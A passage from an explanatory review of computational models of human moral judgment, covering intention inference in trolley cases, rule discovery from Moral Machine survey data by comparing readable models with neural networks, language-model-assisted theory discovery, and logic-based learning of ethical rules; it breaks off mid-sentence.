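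An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so the model considers many possible agents. Most wish nobody harm, a few want someone dead, and some care more about loved ones than about strangers. The model predicts what each would do, discards those who would have acted differently from the real agent, and counts how many of the rest intended harm. If the real agent saves one stranger by killing two, few well-meaning candidates remain, so malice becomes a likely explanation. Malice is less likely if the agent kills two strangers to save a brother, because love for the brother could explain the choice.

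The last step combines intention with outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent intended harm and *d* the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Then

permissibility = 0.8 × 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *p*))) + 0.2 × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*d*)).

The first term falls as the suspicion of intended harm grows, and the second rises with the net number of lives saved. If five people are saved and one dies, *d* is 4. The formula gives 87% if *p* is 0, 55% if it is 0.3 and 16% if it is 1, so the same number of deaths and lives saved can come out as clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, depending on *p*.

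Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about eleven scenarios in which a man called Hank throws a switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. A version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

These figures are weaker evidence for double effect than they look. The researchers measured the fit on the same answers they used to set the parameters, and all eleven line-ups used the plain side track, where the victim is never a means. The fit shows that the model captures how people infer motives from numbers and kinship. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked only that the model agrees with published findings about which case people find worse. If hitting the man counts as intended harm, *p* is close to 1 and the formula predicts about 16% approval, but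 72% of survey respondents endorsed the sacrifice. The model ranks the cases correctly but makes the penalty for using someone far too heavy. The survey asked what the man at the switch should do, while Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked what was permissible, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

The counterfactual test isn't specific to morality. It would work equally well for deciding whether someone who took a detour intended to buy milk. This fits the view of Cushman and Young (2011), who trace many patterns in moral judgment to general habits of attributing causes and intentions. On their account, the difference between means and side effects matters because people see a means as intended, and the difference between acting and failing to act matters because people see the one who acts as the cause. Mikhail instead argues for an innate moral faculty. A rule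 meant only to predict verdicts can use "the agent intended the harm" as a feature whichever view is correct.

### Dilemmas that vary one feature at a time

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that in the usual trolley problems, saving more people always requires acting, and obeying the norm against killing always means doing nothing. Someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge to save five people may therefore respect the norm or may just prefer not to act. They propose a reversed footbridge case, in which the man is already falling in front of the trolley and the agent could save him by grabbing his arm. Here, obeying the norm requires acting, and the five survive only if the agent does nothing.

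Gawronski and Ng review a choice model that separates these influences. A response follows consequences with probability *C*. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If neither applies, the person chooses inaction with probability *I*. The chance of pushing in the original case is

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*),

which is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose 10% of people push. That could come from *C* = 0, *N* = 0.8 and *I* = 0.5, in which case 90% would grab the falling man's arm. It could also come from *C* = 0, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.9, in which case only 10% would. Researchers can tell these apart only by using several versions of each dilemma, and the model uses four. When the same people answered again a month later, their estimates of *C* and *N* correlated with the earlier ones at above 0.8, but those of *I* at only 0.41, so an individual's taste for inaction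 is much harder to pin down.

Writing many versions of a dilemma by hand is slow, so *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to fill in templates based on causal diagrams. Each scenario has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would happen anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily close it to residents. In the unavoidable version, a city mandate would have closed the park regardless. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop it.

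The full set has 50 scenarios and 400 items. One hundred people rated 80 of the items on five-point scales for whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Fränken and colleagues estimated these differences, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
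| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Judgments of both permissibility and intention depended more on whether the harm was avoidable than on whether it was a means. For permissibility, the effect of avoidability was more than twice as large. Participants also rated harmful actions as slightly more permissible than harmful omissions, although the researchers had predicted the reverse. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect here, but the interval excludes zero.

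All the effects are small, perhaps partly because the harms were mild. The researchers kept only mild harms because severe harm can hide the influence of other factors. They also suspect that failing to stop a colleague feels different from failing to stop a trolley, and that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not. *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014), which used a more conventional set of dilemmas, reported that people accepted harm less readily when it was avoidable, when it was a means to an end and when the agent inflicted it personally. They accepted it more readily when their own life was at stake.

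### The charge of fitting after the fact

The doctrine of double effect can give different verdicts on the same act, depending on how the act is described. Philippa Foot illustrated this problem in 1967 with potholers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blow him up with dynamite, then explain that they only wanted him out of the way, not dead. Someone who pushes a man off the footbridge could likewise claim to have wanted a heavy object on the track and merely foreseen that it would be a man. A theorist who chooses the description after seeing people's judgments can make the rule fit them, so the rule does not explain them.

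Mikhail answers that he took battery and double effect from existing law and moral theory, which had defined them long before anyone ran a trolley experiment. The counterfactual test of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leaves even less room for redescription, because a computer works out which effects the agent intended. But a person still draws the diagram, which has one entry for hitting the man and another for killing him. If the first entry were only "the trolley stops", the collision could be classed as a side effect.

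Predictions about new cases are a better defence of these rules. Double effect implies that the extra stretch of track in the loop case makes a moral difference, though Thomson thought it could not, and in all 42 countries respondents were less willing to divert the trolley when the track looped back. Fränken and colleagues preregistered their predictions. Those about means and avoidable harm held, but the one about action and omission failed, so rules of this kind can be tested and found wrong.

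The charge is stronger against the details. Double effect as Mikhail states it forbids both the loop and the footbridge sacrifices, and does not explain why people object much less to the loop. His footbridge diagram has three batteries among the means, while the loop diagram has one. Counting each battery separately would correctly rank the footbridge as worse, but nothing in the original principle involves counting, so this would be the kind of repair that critics complain about. The evidence supports a feature for harm as a means, with a modest weight that increases when the agent touches the victim, but not an absolute ban.

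### What the Moral Machine holds fixed

The Moral Machine varies only one of these features.

| Feature | In the Moral Machine |
|---|---|
| Action or inaction | varies: the car swerves or stays on course |
| Means or side effect | fixed: no victim's body stops the car to save the others |
| Personal force | fixed: nobody pushes anyone |
| Avoidable or unavoidable harm | fixed: whoever dies in one outcome survives in the other |
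| The agent's motives | fixed: the survey gives none |

The survey isolates the effect of action better than the classic cases do. Saving more people only sometimes requires a swerve, so researchers can estimate a separate penalty for swerving.

These methods cannot learn how a feature affects moral judgments if the feature never varies in the data. Logistic regression adjusts a weight only when the two sides of a decision differ on its feature. The two sides do not differ on harm as a means in any of the 40 million decisions, so that weight stays at its initial value. Clauses and ordered lists cannot learn from the feature either, because a condition that is always true or always false does not help predict any answer. A neural network with any number of layers would also fail to learn the distinction from the same decisions.

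Dilemmas about cars can include these features too. For example, a survey could show a car that will hit five people unless it first hits one person, whose body stops it. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) describes a driver who swerves and either hits an old lady directly or hits a scaffold that collapses and kills her. Survey designers could also describe the agent. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests AI models on trolley cases that specify the race, sex and occupation of both the person at the switch and the victims.

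## Finding missing rules by comparing a simple model with a neural network

Even for features that do vary in the Moral Machine, a weighted score has no term for how they combine, which causes some of its worst mistakes. A researcher could add such terms, but there are too many to consider one by one, since the survey's characters, signals and car positions yield more than 11,000 combinations of three features. Significance tests would not narrow these down much, because with 15 million decisions even a trivial effect can be statistically significant.

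In April 2020 Agrawal and colleagues published a way of choosing which rules to add, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call it *scientific regret minimization*, and it goes like this:

1. Train a neural network to predict the choices, without building in any theory.
2. Fit a readable model to the same choices.
3. List the dilemmas on which the two models disagree most.
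4. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add it to the readable model as a new rule.
5. Refit, and repeat until the two models predict about equally well.

The word "regret" in the name comes from machine learning, where it means the gap between how well a method did and how well it could have done. The readable model's mistakes matter only if the network's predictions show that they were avoidable.

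Their starting model was the combined score, with its 22 weights for characters, swerving and crossing illegally. The neural network received the same information as 42 inputs and had three layers of 32 units, with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers in total. It predicted worse than the score on small samples. In the shorter paper by Agrawal and colleagues, it predicted better only with more than about 100,000 decisions. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the same pattern for choices between gambles. Psychologists' models tended to beat general-purpose machine learning when trained on 90 pairs of gambles, but with more than 10,000 pairs a neural network beat every existing theory.

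### Raw and smoothed residuals

A more familiar way to improve a model is to look at where it differs most from the data. For one dilemma, let *f* be the true share of people who would spare the left side, *g* the readable model's prediction, and *y* the share in the data. The data contain noise *ε*, so *y* = *f* + *ε*. The *raw residual* is then

*y* − *g* = (*f* − *g*) + *ε*.

The part in brackets is the true residual, which is what the researcher wants to know. Squaring both sides and averaging over dilemmas gives

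average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + *σ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The cross term 2*ε*(*f* − *g*) drops out because the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the model's error. If the true share is 80%, the model predicts 60% and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the squared raw residual averages 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the model is exactly right, it still averages 0.01.

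The larger problem is that researchers look at the top of the list. If opinion is evenly split on a dilemma and a hundred people judge it, chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 points. The largest such error is likely to be about 14 points among a hundred dilemmas and about 25 points among a million. Noise therefore fills more of the top places as a survey covers more dilemmas.

The *smoothed residual* compares the readable model with the network's prediction, *n*, instead of with the data:

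*n* − *g* = (*f* − *g*) + (*n* − *f*).

The smoothed residual contains the network's own error instead of the noise, so on average it is closer to the true residual when the average of (*n* − *f*)² is smaller than *σ*². Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this by simulating noisy points from a known curve. Smoothed residuals tracked the true ones better once the network's error had fallen below the noise.

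The condition they write down is slightly different, because they square the whole smoothed residual:

average of 2(*f* − *g*)(*n* − *f*) + average of (*n* − *f*)² < *σ*².

The two conditions agree when the network's errors are unrelated to the readable model's, but not when both models make the same mistake. Suppose the true share is again 80% and the readable model predicts 60%, but the network predicts 65%. The left-hand side is −0.06 + 0.0225 = −0.0375, which is below a noise variance of 0.01. Yet the smoothed residual is only 5 points when the true one is 20, because the method can't detect the part of the error that the network shares.

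Nobody knows the true shares in real data, so neither condition can be checked directly. Agrawal and colleagues treated the dataset as large enough once the network predicted better than the choice model.

### The 649 people who seemed to prefer pets

The largest raw residual in the Moral Machine data shows why the distinction matters. In a dilemma with no crossing signal, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the car kill the four humans. The combined score predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%.

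Agrawal and colleagues looked for similar dilemmas that at least fifty people had answered. In each, the car was heading for some mix of men, women, girls and male executives, an equal number of pets were in the other lane, and there was no signal. They found 45, including the original. In the other 44, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans. A researcher who trusted the raw residual would have looked for a rule to explain why people choose to kill this group.

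The odd result can't be ordinary sampling variation, although Agrawal and colleagues call it noise. If the true rate were about 17% and people answered independently, a rate of 99.4% in 649 answers would be almost impossible. A recording fault, or someone answering the same dilemma hundreds of times, seems more likely. Comparing the result with the network's prediction helps in either case, because that prediction is based on thousands of similar dilemmas.

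The second-largest raw residual overstates a real error in the score. The car is heading for an elderly woman and a pregnant woman crossing on red, and can swerve into a dog and a cat crossing on green. The score predicted that 59.1% of people would choose to kill the women, but in the data only 5.1% of 924 people did. In twelve similar dilemmas the figure ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%, a range that includes the network's prediction of 25.8%. Measured against that prediction, the score was too high by about 33 points rather than 54.

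Adding rules doesn't remove such cases. The dilemma with 649 respondents still topped the raw list before every later round. Next was usually a dilemma in which none of 1,124 respondents killed the left side, although the network predicted that 44% would.

### Jaywalking humans and law-abiding pets

The largest smoothed residuals had an obvious theme. In each of the top five, a human was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The shorter paper gives several examples of the same kind:

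| Human in the car's path, crossing on red | Animal in the other lane, crossing on green | People who spared the human | Combined score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in a stroller | Cat | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% |
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Male doctor | Dog | 68.8% | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| Elderly woman | Cat | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |

The score fails here for the same reason as with the man and the cat earlier, because the penalties for crossing on red and for requiring a swerve together outweigh the human's value. Changing any single weight can't fix this, since raising the value of an elderly woman, for example, would also change the scores in every dilemma that sets her against other people.

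Agrawal and colleagues instead added a rule that favours the humans only when one side is all human and the other all animal. They call such a contrast an *axis of difference*, a dimension on which the two groups as wholes differ. Unlike an ordinary weight, which applies to a character wherever it appears, this rule depends on both sides at once, so it no longer applies if a man joins the cat.

Dilemmas that set the old against the young were further down the list. When a car was heading for a girl crossing on red and could swerve into an elderly woman crossing on green, 66% of people spared the girl, but the score predicted 36%. Species and age are two of the six contrasts the survey's designers built into it, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six.

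They also gave the six contrasts to the network as extra inputs. This helped on small samples but made almost no difference on large ones, which suggests that the network was already computing them from the character counts. Detecting such a contrast requires checking all twenty character types together, so a search through small combinations of features will miss it. Agrawal and colleagues tried such a search. They began with 1,562 features, including every combination of two or three, and repeatedly removed those whose weights they could not distinguish from zero. After fourteen rounds, the model had 181 features and an AUC of 0.819. Adding only the six contrasts gave an AUC of 0.823.

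Anyone who had read the survey's design would probably have tried those six axes without a network. The first round is therefore better evidence that the method works than that it discovers anything new. The later rounds went beyond the survey's own categories.

### Four rounds of additions

In the second round, Agrawal and colleagues added contrasts that the designers had not built in, such as pregnant women or doctors against other humans. They also split age into young against adult, adult against old, and young against old. In the third and fourth rounds they let the axes interact with the signal and the car's position, first one at a time and then together.

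| Model | Held-out accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six axes of difference | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Round 2: further axes | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3: axis with signal or car's position | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Round 4: axis with signal and car's position | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

Accuracy rises by only 1.2 percentage points, against a ceiling that the paper puts at 80.4%. But accuracy misses much of the improvement because it changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. The largest disagreement with the network was 43 points at the start, 33 after the first round, 27 after the second, and 28 after the third.

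The published weights show how the new rules deal with the elderly woman and the cat:

| Term in the final model | Contribution to the woman's lead |
|---|---|
| Elderly woman | 0.264 |
| Cat on the other side | −0.285 |
| She crosses on red, the cat on green | −1.115 |
| Car must swerve to spare her | −0.427 |
| Humans against animals | 1.034 |
| Humans against animals, car heading for the humans | 0.828 |
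| Humans against animals, humans crossing on red | 0.313 |
| Humans against animals, both of these | 0.189 |

The total is 0.801, which gives her a 69% chance of being spared, close to the 67% of people who spared her. Without the last four terms, her chance would have been 17%.

Anyone can check this sum by hand, but the full model is harder to read. It has 211 weights, compared with 22 in the combined score, and each weight now means little on its own. For example, a dog has a higher weight (0.333) than an elderly man (0.271), but adding the terms for humans against animals removes the apparent preference for dogs. Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable. That is true of any single prediction, but working out how much the model favours the young requires combining weights from several age axes.

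### Three preregistered experiments

A researcher who keeps inspecting mistakes and adding rules may only be describing quirks of one dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three effects they had found this way, preregistered their predictions and tested them on new participants.

The researchers recruited 2,086 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each $0.50 to judge 28 dilemmas. Fourteen dilemmas tested the predictions and nine added variety. The other five checked attention by offering a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone in more than one of these. They had planned for 1,956 participants after exclusions.

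The humans-against-animals rule began to fail when the human was a criminal, so the model needed a separate rule for that case. In the experiment, people chose whether to spare a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an elderly man or another man. Varying the signal and the car's position produced 24 dilemmas, each judged 326 times. Participants spared criminals 11% to 28% less often than the other humans, a difference of 9 to 24 percentage points in the results table. All eighteen comparisons were significant.

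Most participants (63% to 78%) still chose to spare the criminal rather than the dog. When the car was heading for a criminal crossing on red, 63% of participants spared him, compared with 37% of Moral Machine respondents.

The experiment confirms the gap between criminals and other people, but a low weight for criminals would also produce a gap, without a separate rule. The evidence for a separate rule comes from the Moral Machine data, where people choose to save criminals over animals less often than the criminals' weight alone would predict. In the final model, a criminal's weight is 0.432 lower than a man's, and the terms for criminals against animals subtract another 0.70 to 1.15, depending on the signal and the car's position.

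Agrawal and colleagues call the effect "criminal dehumanization", on the view that people withhold from criminals a protection they give to other humans. The choices alone don't show that respondents see criminals as less than human, because someone who chooses a dog over a criminal may just think he is a bad person. Similarly, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* found that judgments of bad character predicted how harshly people would punish violent criminals. Participants also rated whether the criminals had traits that set humans apart from animals, such as being rational or civilized, but the denial of these traits did not predict punishment.

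**Children who cross illegally.** This prediction came from the earlier finding that people excuse a girl who crosses on red alone more readily than one who crosses with an adult. Participants chose between a child and an elderly person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. Each of the 24 dilemmas received 489 judgments. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that adding the adults would affect judgments in the four comparisons where the child was crossing on red, and in none of the other eight. Three of the four predicted effects were significant, as was one of the other eight.

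This is the weakest of the three confirmations. The four predicted differences were 5 to 8 points, compared with 11 to 13 in the Moral Machine data. Only one of them would be significant at a threshold corrected for four tests (0.0125 instead of 0.05). In the supplement's table of experimental results, participants also spared a boy crossing on red in the car's path 71% of the time with an adult beside him and 64% without one, the reverse of the claimed effect. The most likely explanation is that the column headings were swapped, since children are spared more often when alone in both the paper's text and the Moral Machine data.

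The last experiment set men against women and large people against athletes, in 24 dilemmas with 326 judgments each. When a missing signal left it unclear whether the person in the car's path was crossing legally, people treated that person as about halfway between lawful and unlawful if they tended to favour them, but gave less favoured people no benefit of the doubt. With no signal, 55% spared a woman in the car's path, close to the 50% average of the two conditions with signals. Only 14% spared a man, compared with an average of 25%. The results for large people were similar to those for men. All four differences that Agrawal and colleagues predicted appeared, and the four comparisons they expected to show no difference showed none.

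They suggest that people reason towards the verdict they want, and assume that the less favoured person was probably breaking the law. The shape of the logistic curve explains part of the result without that assumption. The curve flattens near zero, so a value halfway between two others doesn't give the percentage halfway between theirs. With the final model's signal weight of 1.115, if 14% of participants spare a man when there is no signal, 33% would spare him if he crossed on green and 5% if he crossed on red. Those average 19%, so the curve alone accounts for about 5 of the 11 points. A stronger reaction to signals among these participants could account for the rest, and comparing percentages can't rule that out.

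### What still depends on judgment

After the computer ranks the disagreements, a person decides what they have in common, and there may be several reasonable answers. Someone reading the list of jaywalkers and pets could have proposed that signals matter less when one side is only animals, since a cat can't obey a traffic light. The final model also contains this rule. Its signal weight alone lowers a group's lead by 2.23 when the light changes from green to red, but the extra terms for humans against animals reduce the drop to about 0.8.

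Agrawal and colleagues defend the human step as a safeguard. They cite medical image models that learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, which helped in training but had nothing to do with disease. A person would probably reject that as a rule. But a person can also be too quick to see a familiar theme, and the paper does not report whether a second reader, given the same list, would have named the same rules.

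When to stop refining the model is also a judgment. Agrawal and colleagues stopped when they could bring the readable model no closer to the network. The first round took the model from 22 weights to 28 and raised the AUC by 0.009. The next three rounds together added 183 weights and raised it by another 0.007. Someone who wanted a rule to apply by hand could reasonably have stopped after the first round.

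The network's predictions are well calibrated overall, so when it predicts 70%, about 70% of people choose that side, but it can be well off in particular cases. In one dilemma between old and young, 52.3% of 5,758 people chose to kill the left side, while the network predicted 40.3% and the combined score predicted 63.5%. With that many answers, chance would move the observed share by less than a point, so the data are almost certainly more accurate than the network here, unless they are corrupted as in the dilemma with 649 respondents. Smoothed residuals are most useful where few people have answered. Where many have, it is worth checking the residuals against the data.

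A more recent network does not do much better. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on Moral Machine answers. With about 104,000 parameters, it predicted 77.1% of decisions in dilemmas it had not seen. The paper used a different subset of the data, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the older network's 76.8%, but it doesn't suggest that the older network missed much. Adding a criminal to a group lowered the group's predicted chance of being spared by 10 percentage points, twice as much as adding a cat.

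### Handing the step to language models

Agrawal and colleagues left automating this step to future work, and since 2024 researchers have begun to do it with language models. *Centaur* (2024) introduced a language model of the same name, fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments to predict participants' choices. It can serve as the reference network in studies far too small to train one.

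In the test task, people judged which of two products was better, using yes-or-no ratings from four experts of known reliability. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers scored this rule by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures poor fit and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In the choices that only Centaur predicted well, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. The researchers identified this pattern themselves and replaced the strict order of steps with a weighted average of the two strategies, which lowered the score to 71.7.

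In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) replaced that person with a program. It collects the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the readable model does and sends them, with the model's code, to the language model Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the code. The researchers started from three textbook strategies and ran the program ten times on each. After five rounds, the rewritten models had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best reached 71.7. One of the best gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a pattern that turned up repeatedly. The best score somewhat overstates how good the model is, because it was picked from thirty runs judged on the same choices that had guided the rewriting, and AIC does not correct for the number of formulas tried.

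This method depends on Centaur predicting human choices accurately. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task outside its training data and found that it predicted choices less well than a model built for that task. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to skip data collection in a new domain. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour without explaining cognition. That matters less here, because the reference network only has to predict choices, and the readable model provides the explanation.

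Two systems from 2026 don't use a network like Centaur. In one, described in *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei, 2026), language-model agents read the cases a base model predicts worst and write corrections as short programs. The corrections improved the base model on all nine datasets tested, which ranged from biomedical to socioeconomic. Rezaei calls the corrections hypotheses, not validated mechanisms. The method appears to use raw residuals, so the agents may also be explaining noise.

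*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reduces that risk by collecting new data in every round. Griffiths co-authored both this paper and the 2020 method. In the paper's system, AutoCog, language-model agents defend two rival theories and design an experiment on which the theories disagree. The agents run the experiment on people recruited online and rewrite the theory that did worse. In the product task, five rounds with 250 participants cut the best theory's mean squared error from 0.093 to 0.0097. The resulting rule also predicted choices in an older study better than the textbook strategies did.

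When the experts gave scores instead of yes-or-no ratings, AutoCog found a rule in which each extra point counts for less as the score rises, much like the diminishing value of extra lives described earlier. Jagadish and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study with new participants. When people chose between a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and an equal one at the high end, they chose the low end 58% of the time, while a plain weighted sum predicts 50%. The rule also predicted that raising all the scores equally would weaken people's preferences, which it did, but only slightly (from 77.4% to 74.5%).

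AutoCog also has a bias towards familiar ideas. When Jagadish and colleagues simulated participants who followed odd strategies, such as going against the majority of experts, the system needed twenty rounds instead of five to come close to those strategies. AutoCog doesn't check that a theory's program does what its verbal description says, so even a readable description may be wrong.

None of these systems has been applied to trolley-style dilemmas. The closest is COMETH. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes how 101 people were asked to blame, support or stay neutral about acts such as euthanasia, stealing and killing to protect someone, in 300 short scenarios. COMETH groups scenarios that drew similar judgments, and a language model then names yes-or-no features that distinguish the groups. A weighted score over those features predicted the majority's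 answer about 60% of the time, against about 30% for the same language models asked directly. With three possible answers, guessing would also achieve roughly 30%. COMETH had the advantage of having learned from the survey answers. Its results varied widely between runs, depending mainly on the quality of the features.

A human reader might have questioned some of the features. For example, the list for a scenario in which a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night includes "Late at night", "Rural barn" and "Armed attacker". The barn may be morally irrelevant, and there is no indication in the scenario that the stranger was armed.

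## Learning logical rules and their exceptions from example cases

The models in the last section add weighted features. A computer can also use example cases to learn rules made of clauses, like the invented rule in the first section about sparing two children. This method is called inductive logic programming. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which applies it to legal decisions, describes it as a search for a set of rules that explains the given examples using background knowledge.

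Edmond Awad, first author of the 2018 Moral Machine paper, later tried learning logical rules from a small part of the survey's data. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) wanted rules that a machine could follow and a policymaker could read.

### Duties, differences and lower bounds

Their introductory example is a care robot whose patient refuses to take a medicine. The robot can accept the refusal or notify a doctor. Three duties bear on the choice: to minimise harm, to maximise benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Subtracting the numbers for accepting from those for notifying shows how much better or worse notifying does on each duty. An illustrative rule for these differences is:

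- notify if the harm difference is at least 1, or
- notify if the benefit difference is at least 2 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

Each condition sets a lower bound on how much better an action does than the alternative. If the bound is negative, the action may do worse by up to that amount.

Bounds allow combinations of verdicts that a weighted score can't produce. Suppose no harm is at stake, and notifying the doctor gains 2 on benefit and loses 1 on autonomy. The second clause holds, so the robot notifies the doctor. If notifying instead gains 4 on benefit and loses 2 on autonomy, the clause fails because the loss of autonomy is too great. A weighted score would favor the same action in both cases, because doubling every difference only doubles the gap between the two actions' scores.

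### Sixteen dilemmas from the Moral Machine

For the survey data, Awad and colleagues chose dilemmas with one person on one side and two on the other. One side is male and the other female, one side is crossing legally and the other illegally, and the car is heading for one of the two sides. These contrasts combine in eight ways, and each combination appears once with adults and once with children, which makes sixteen cases.

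The six duties are to spare as many persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and young people as possible. In Case 1, the car spares a woman crossing illegally if it continues, and two men crossing legally if it swerves.

| Duty | Continue | Swerve | Swerve minus continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Females | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Adults | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lawful | −1 | 2 | 3 |
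| Males | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Young | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative number for a sex means that the action kills people of that sex. A negative number for lawfulness means that the people the action spares are breaking the law.

The verdicts came from about 15,500 responses by about 1,200 people, with 400 to 1,800 responses per case. Awad and colleagues used the majority's choice as the correct answer. In Case 1 the majority swerved, so the last column is a positive example, which the rule should accept. Reversing the column's signs gives a negative example, which the rule should reject. The sixteen cases supply sixteen examples of each kind.

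The positive examples from the survey are:

| Cases | Whom the majority spared | Persons | Females | Adults | Lawful | Males | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 15 | two men over one woman | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 16 | two boys over one girl | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 9 | one man over two women | −1 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 10 | one boy over two girls | −1 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
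| 5, 13 | one woman over two men | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 6, 14 | one girl over two boys | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 7, 11 | two women over one man | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 8, 12 | two girls over one boy | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The lawful column is 3 throughout. In all sixteen cases, the majority spared the side that was crossing legally, even when that meant letting two people die to save one. The ordered list in the first section, which ranked the number of lives above legality, would get eight of the sixteen wrong.

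There are only eight different rows because the two cases in each row differ only in whether the car must swerve to spare the lawful side, and none of the six duties concerns swerving.

### Searching from the general to the specific

The main algorithm starts with a clause that accepts everything and tightens it:

1. Set every bound to −4, the lowest value in the data.
2. Raise the bounds step by step until the clause accepts no negative example.
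3. Set aside the positive examples that the clause accepts.
4. If any positive examples remain, start a new clause for them and join it to the others with "or".

On the survey's verdicts, this produced two clauses:

- females at least −3, lawful at least −2 and young at least −1, or
- lawful at least −2, males at least 2 and young at least −1.

The bounds still at −4 exclude nothing, so they can be removed. The first clause accepts every row of the table except the two with −4 for females. The second accepts those two because their value for males is 2. Every negative example has −3 for lawful, so both clauses reject it. The rule therefore classifies all 32 examples correctly.

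It is also more complicated than it needs to be, because "lawful at least −2" would separate the examples without the conditions on sex and youth. Awad and colleagues reach this one-condition clause in their walk-through of the search, when they rule out the reverse of Case 1. Given the survey's verdicts, the search could have stopped there. The extra conditions must come from the order in which the program raised the bounds, not from the respondents' choices.

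They could still decide a new case. Suppose one man is crossing legally on one side, and two women and a man are crossing illegally on the other. Sparing the lawful man scores −4 for females and 0 for males, so neither clause accepts it. Neither accepts sparing the other three, so the rule leaves the choice open. If the sexes are swapped, the first clause accepts sparing the lawful woman. A reader could easily take this difference for a finding about how people value men and women.

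The bound on lawfulness is also partly arbitrary, because the lawful difference is always 3 or −3 in these cases and any whole number from −2 to 3 would give the same verdicts. The choice matters when one woman is crossing legally and another illegally. Sparing the lawful woman gives a difference of 1 − (−1) = 2, and sparing the other gives −2, which still meets the bound, so the rule accepts both actions. Awad and colleagues sum up the policy in the survey data as "spare the legal over the illegal", but their rule doesn't favor either woman in this case, the simplest dilemma of that kind.

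### Searching from the specific to the general

A second algorithm, Find-S, works in the opposite direction and learns a single clause. It starts with bounds so high that nothing passes, then lowers each bound to the smallest value found in any positive example. It does not use the negative examples. Awad and colleagues suggest that the narrower clause it produces is more useful for stating a policy, while the broader clauses from the first algorithm are more useful for guiding a machine in new situations.

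For the survey's verdicts, the bounds are the smallest values in each column of the table above:

persons at least −1, adults at least −1, lawful at least 3 and young at least −1.

The bounds for females and males are −4 and have no effect. This clause accepts all sixteen positive examples and no negative ones. It seems to mean that the car should spare the lawful side if this kills at most one more person than sparing the other side. The limit of one comes from the design, since no case had a larger difference in numbers, and respondents might have accepted a greater loss. With one person on each side, the clause accepts neither action, because a lawful difference of 2 is below the bound of 3.

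The clause that Awad and colleagues print is different:

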